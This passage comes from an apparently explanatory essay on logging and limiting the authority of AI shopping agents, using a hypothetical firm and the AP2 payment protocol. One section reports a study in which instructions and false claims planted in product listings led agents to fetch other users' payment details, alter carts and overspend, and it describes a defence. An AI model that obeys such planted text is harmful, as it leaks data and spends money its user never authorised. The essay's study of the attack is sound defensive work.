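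An intruder's agent could avoid the logging system entirely by posing as a person. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate their users, for example by operating a web browser, and the services they visit can't tell. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that an agent with a valid login but no identification looks the same as a malicious bot. Browsers can require logged certificates because a public website has no other way to make a secure connection they will accept. An online shop, by contrast, also accepts logins from human customers, and an agent with a stolen password can log in as one of them.

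Refusal therefore protects only sales channels that require a grant. A wholesaler could require a grant for every large order, including orders from people. Blackburn and colleagues' system works this way, applying the same authority checks to a finance director's bank transfer as to an agent's payment.

### How quickly an agent can spend

WhatsApp publishes a new epoch about every minute. Apple allows itself up to 48 hours to log a key, though it usually takes minutes. These delays are only part of the time it takes to detect an attack. McMillion also counts how old an answer the app will accept, how often owners' devices actually check, and how far an auditor can fall behind. The owner's device also has to be online to check.

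For Lindholm, the delays might look like this (the times are illustrative):

- The platform logs the false grant: 5 minutes.
- Lindholm's software next checks the firm's list: up to 60 minutes.
- Somebody sees the alarm and revokes the grant: 30 minutes.
- Merchants who accept day-old proofs stop honouring the grant: up to 24 hours.

If merchants look up every grant afresh, the intruder has up to 95 minutes. Otherwise it may be more than a day.

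There appears to be no public measurement of how long an agent takes to make a payment. But when the user is absent in AP2, the agent fills the cart, signs the closed mandate and obtains the payment token without waiting for anyone. The security checks add little time, and one that Louck and colleagues describe takes about 3.8 milliseconds. If each order took 30 seconds, an agent could place 190 orders in 95 minutes, and two even within one of WhatsApp's one-minute epochs.

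The 30-minute response time may be optimistic when another company has to act. In September 2025, Microsoft started blocking Fina's certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare's first notice, and Fina revoked the last of them after about eighteen hours.

Revocation can also be incomplete. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authority to it remains valid. This rule is sensible for an agent that works for two departments, but it also means that an intruder who has planted two false grants keeps access until the firm revokes both.

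In one respect, delay matters less for purchases than for messages, because a merchant can hold back a parcel and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can undo an eavesdropper's reading of a message. The exceptions are irreversible payments, including some in digital currencies. Blackburn and colleagues treat a switch to an irreversible payment method as one of the cases where a person must approve the exact transaction.

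A waiting period would do more than faster epochs. McMillion suggests that apps that might lose their stored data could refuse entries that are too new. Merchants could similarly refuse any grant that had been in the log for less than two hours. Lindholm could then find and revoke a false grant before anyone accepted it, and the log would prevent fraud as well as record it. Messaging services can't easily impose such a wait because people expect to use a new phone at once, but a grant that runs for 30 days can usually start two hours late.

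The rule works only if somebody at Lindholm responds in time, and an intruder would probably strike on a Friday evening. Lindholm's software could instead revoke unknown grants automatically, at the risk of stopping a legitimate agent until Monday because of a clerical error. But a firm that trusts its software to do this could also have it sign every grant. Someone who broke into the platform could then no longer forge a grant, and the log would be useful mainly for revealing that somebody had stolen the firm's own signing key.

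### What a valid grant leaves open

When Alice has Bob's real key, the operator can't read anything she encrypts with it, whatever she writes and whatever Bob does next. A merchant with a valid grant knows that the agent may act for Lindholm, but Lindholm doesn't yet know what the agent will do. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an agent given the same prompt twice may take materially different actions.

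Louck and colleagues tested how easily a dishonest merchant could exploit this. They planted text in product listings and measured how often it misled shopping agents built from AP2's sample code.

| Text in the listing | What the agent did | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Fetched another user's payment details | 90% |
| An instruction | Filled a cart that didn't match what the user had seen | 56% |
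| A claim about stock or a product's lineage | Chose a more expensive item | 73.3% |

The carts passed every check in the protocol, and the agent fetched the payment details before there was a mandate to check. The rates are for Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models, which the sample agents use by default. The factual claims also worked on all seventeen Google models in the study, though they worked on one model from another company only 1.2% of the time. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 and built their own testbed, so neither paper measures fraud against real customers. Both papers show that a merchant can misuse an agent's authority without forging anything, and a grant log would not reveal the misuse in any of these cases.

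A narrow grant does limit the loss. AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the limits in the mandate to contain the damage. If Lindholm's agent may spend €5,000, a manipulated agent can waste no more than that, provided that somebody enforces the limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also separates records from enforcement. Records of delegation inform the decision, and services enforce the limits.

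Louck and colleagues go further with a defence that treats the user's signed request as a grant. It ties each request for payment details to the session that made it, and each item in the cart to the listing on display. In their tests, it blocked both attacks that used instructions and raised no false alarms. When an attack used misleading factual claims instead, the cart still matched the listings, so the system could only ask the user to confirm any spending that the request hadn't authorised. The defence also needs the cart and the listings, which a grant log doesn't contain.

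A grant log could still help establish who is responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes that every action carry a signature, which investigators could trace through the chain of delegation to a human principal. The merchant would keep the signed order, and the log would show what authority the agent had that day. Mastercard and Google are developing Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an agent to do. Louck and colleagues point out that such a record helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent the purchase.

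Others argue that a record of authority isn't enough even for this. Kuehlewind and Birkholz, whose architecture records actions alongside grants, point out that ordinary logs often show that a payment happened but not who approved it. A log that recorded only grants would show the approval but not whether the payment was made.

Zhou supports both positions. An agent's capabilities change rarely, while the context in which it uses them changes with every interaction, which is a reason to record the two separately. But Zhou also finds that binding each agent to its declared model and tools, without any other safeguard, leaves agents undefended against six of the twelve attacks considered. Defending against those six would also require proof of what the agent ran and records of its interactions. Zhou chose the twelve attacks and designed the system that stops them, so the count shows which kinds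 of attack a record of authority misses but is little evidence of how common they are.

Recording actions would not make an agent behave properly either. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture doesn't ensure that the underlying model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its users want. But a record of actions would let Lindholm discover that its agent had been buying the more expensive plywood, which a log of grants alone could not reveal.

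### How many grants, and what they give away

WhatsApp's users send hundreds or thousands of messages for every key change. For agents, the ratio of actions to grants of authority depends on how long each grant lasts. A firm with 200 agents that each place 40 orders a day, for example, would place 240,000 orders in a 30-day month.

| Length of each grant | Grants per month | Orders per grant |
|---|---|---|
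| 30 days | 200 | 1,200 |
| One day | 6,000 | 40 |
| One order | 240,000 | 1 |

If every order needs its own grant, the grant log becomes a record of purchases. Blackburn and colleagues' system issues a credential that works for a single transaction, and AP2's closed mandates each authorise one purchase. To avoid recording purchases, a grant log for AP2 would have to include only the open mandates and leave the closed ones with the parties to the sale. When the user is present and approves each purchase directly, there is no open mandate and so nothing to log.

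Security advice favours short grants. The Singapore Consensus recommends credentials that have a defined scope, expire after a limited time and can't be transferred by the agent. The maximum lifetime of web certificates is also falling, to 47 days by 2029, and Yang and Nakarikanti expect the number of routine log entries to multiply. Shorter grants leave an intruder less time, but they give the principal more entries to check. They also make a two-hour waiting period less practical, because a grant for a single order may end before the waiting period does.

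Each grant also reveals more than a key does, since it may name suppliers, budgets and product lines. Zhou warns that showing an agent's full list of tools to another company can leak competitive information, and proposes signatures that let the agent prove one fact without revealing the rest. Lindholm's agent could then prove that its limit covers an order without showing the limit. Zhou's more private version takes 13.8 milliseconds to verify, which is still quick enough for a purchase, compared with about 0.1 for the basic one. An article on the FIDO Alliance's website describes a similar approach in Verifiable Intent, where each party to a transaction receives only the data it needs.

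Even if a log hides its contents, an auditor can still see when entries change. If each firm has one leaf in the main tree, the auditor can watch the same unnamed leaf change over time. WhatsApp avoids this by putting each version of a key at a new, unrelated position. In a grant log with fixed positions, an auditor who knew that Lindholm had opened a workshop in June might recognise the firm by a burst of new grants that month and follow its activity from then on.

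For messaging, McMillion proposes adding fake entries so that the log seems to grow at a constant rate. Business activity comes in bursts, so this would require many fake entries. If the busiest hour has ten times the average number of changes, hiding it completely makes the log ten times as large. With one leaf per firm, the fake changes would also have to disguise each firm's own pattern.

In some arrangements, lookups reveal more than they do in messaging, where the operator already delivers the messages. A company that ran a grant log for many platforms would learn from every lookup which merchant had an order from Lindholm, whose suppliers it might otherwise know nothing about. An agent that carries its own proof avoids this. McMillion describes a messaging version in which the sender puts a saved lookup inside the encrypted message and also supplies any later proofs the recipient needs.

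Access rules can limit what business partners learn. In McMillion's design, someone who has lost permission to look up an entry can't find out whether it has changed since. So a supplier that Lindholm had dropped would not see that the firm had authorised an agent to buy elsewhere.

An action log would expose more than any of this. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifiers linking their records across organisations can reveal how large a piece of work is, who took part and how the steps fit together. They say companies already use similar data from ordinary software to profile accounts. A log of month-long grants would avoid most of this exposure because it would not record individual steps.
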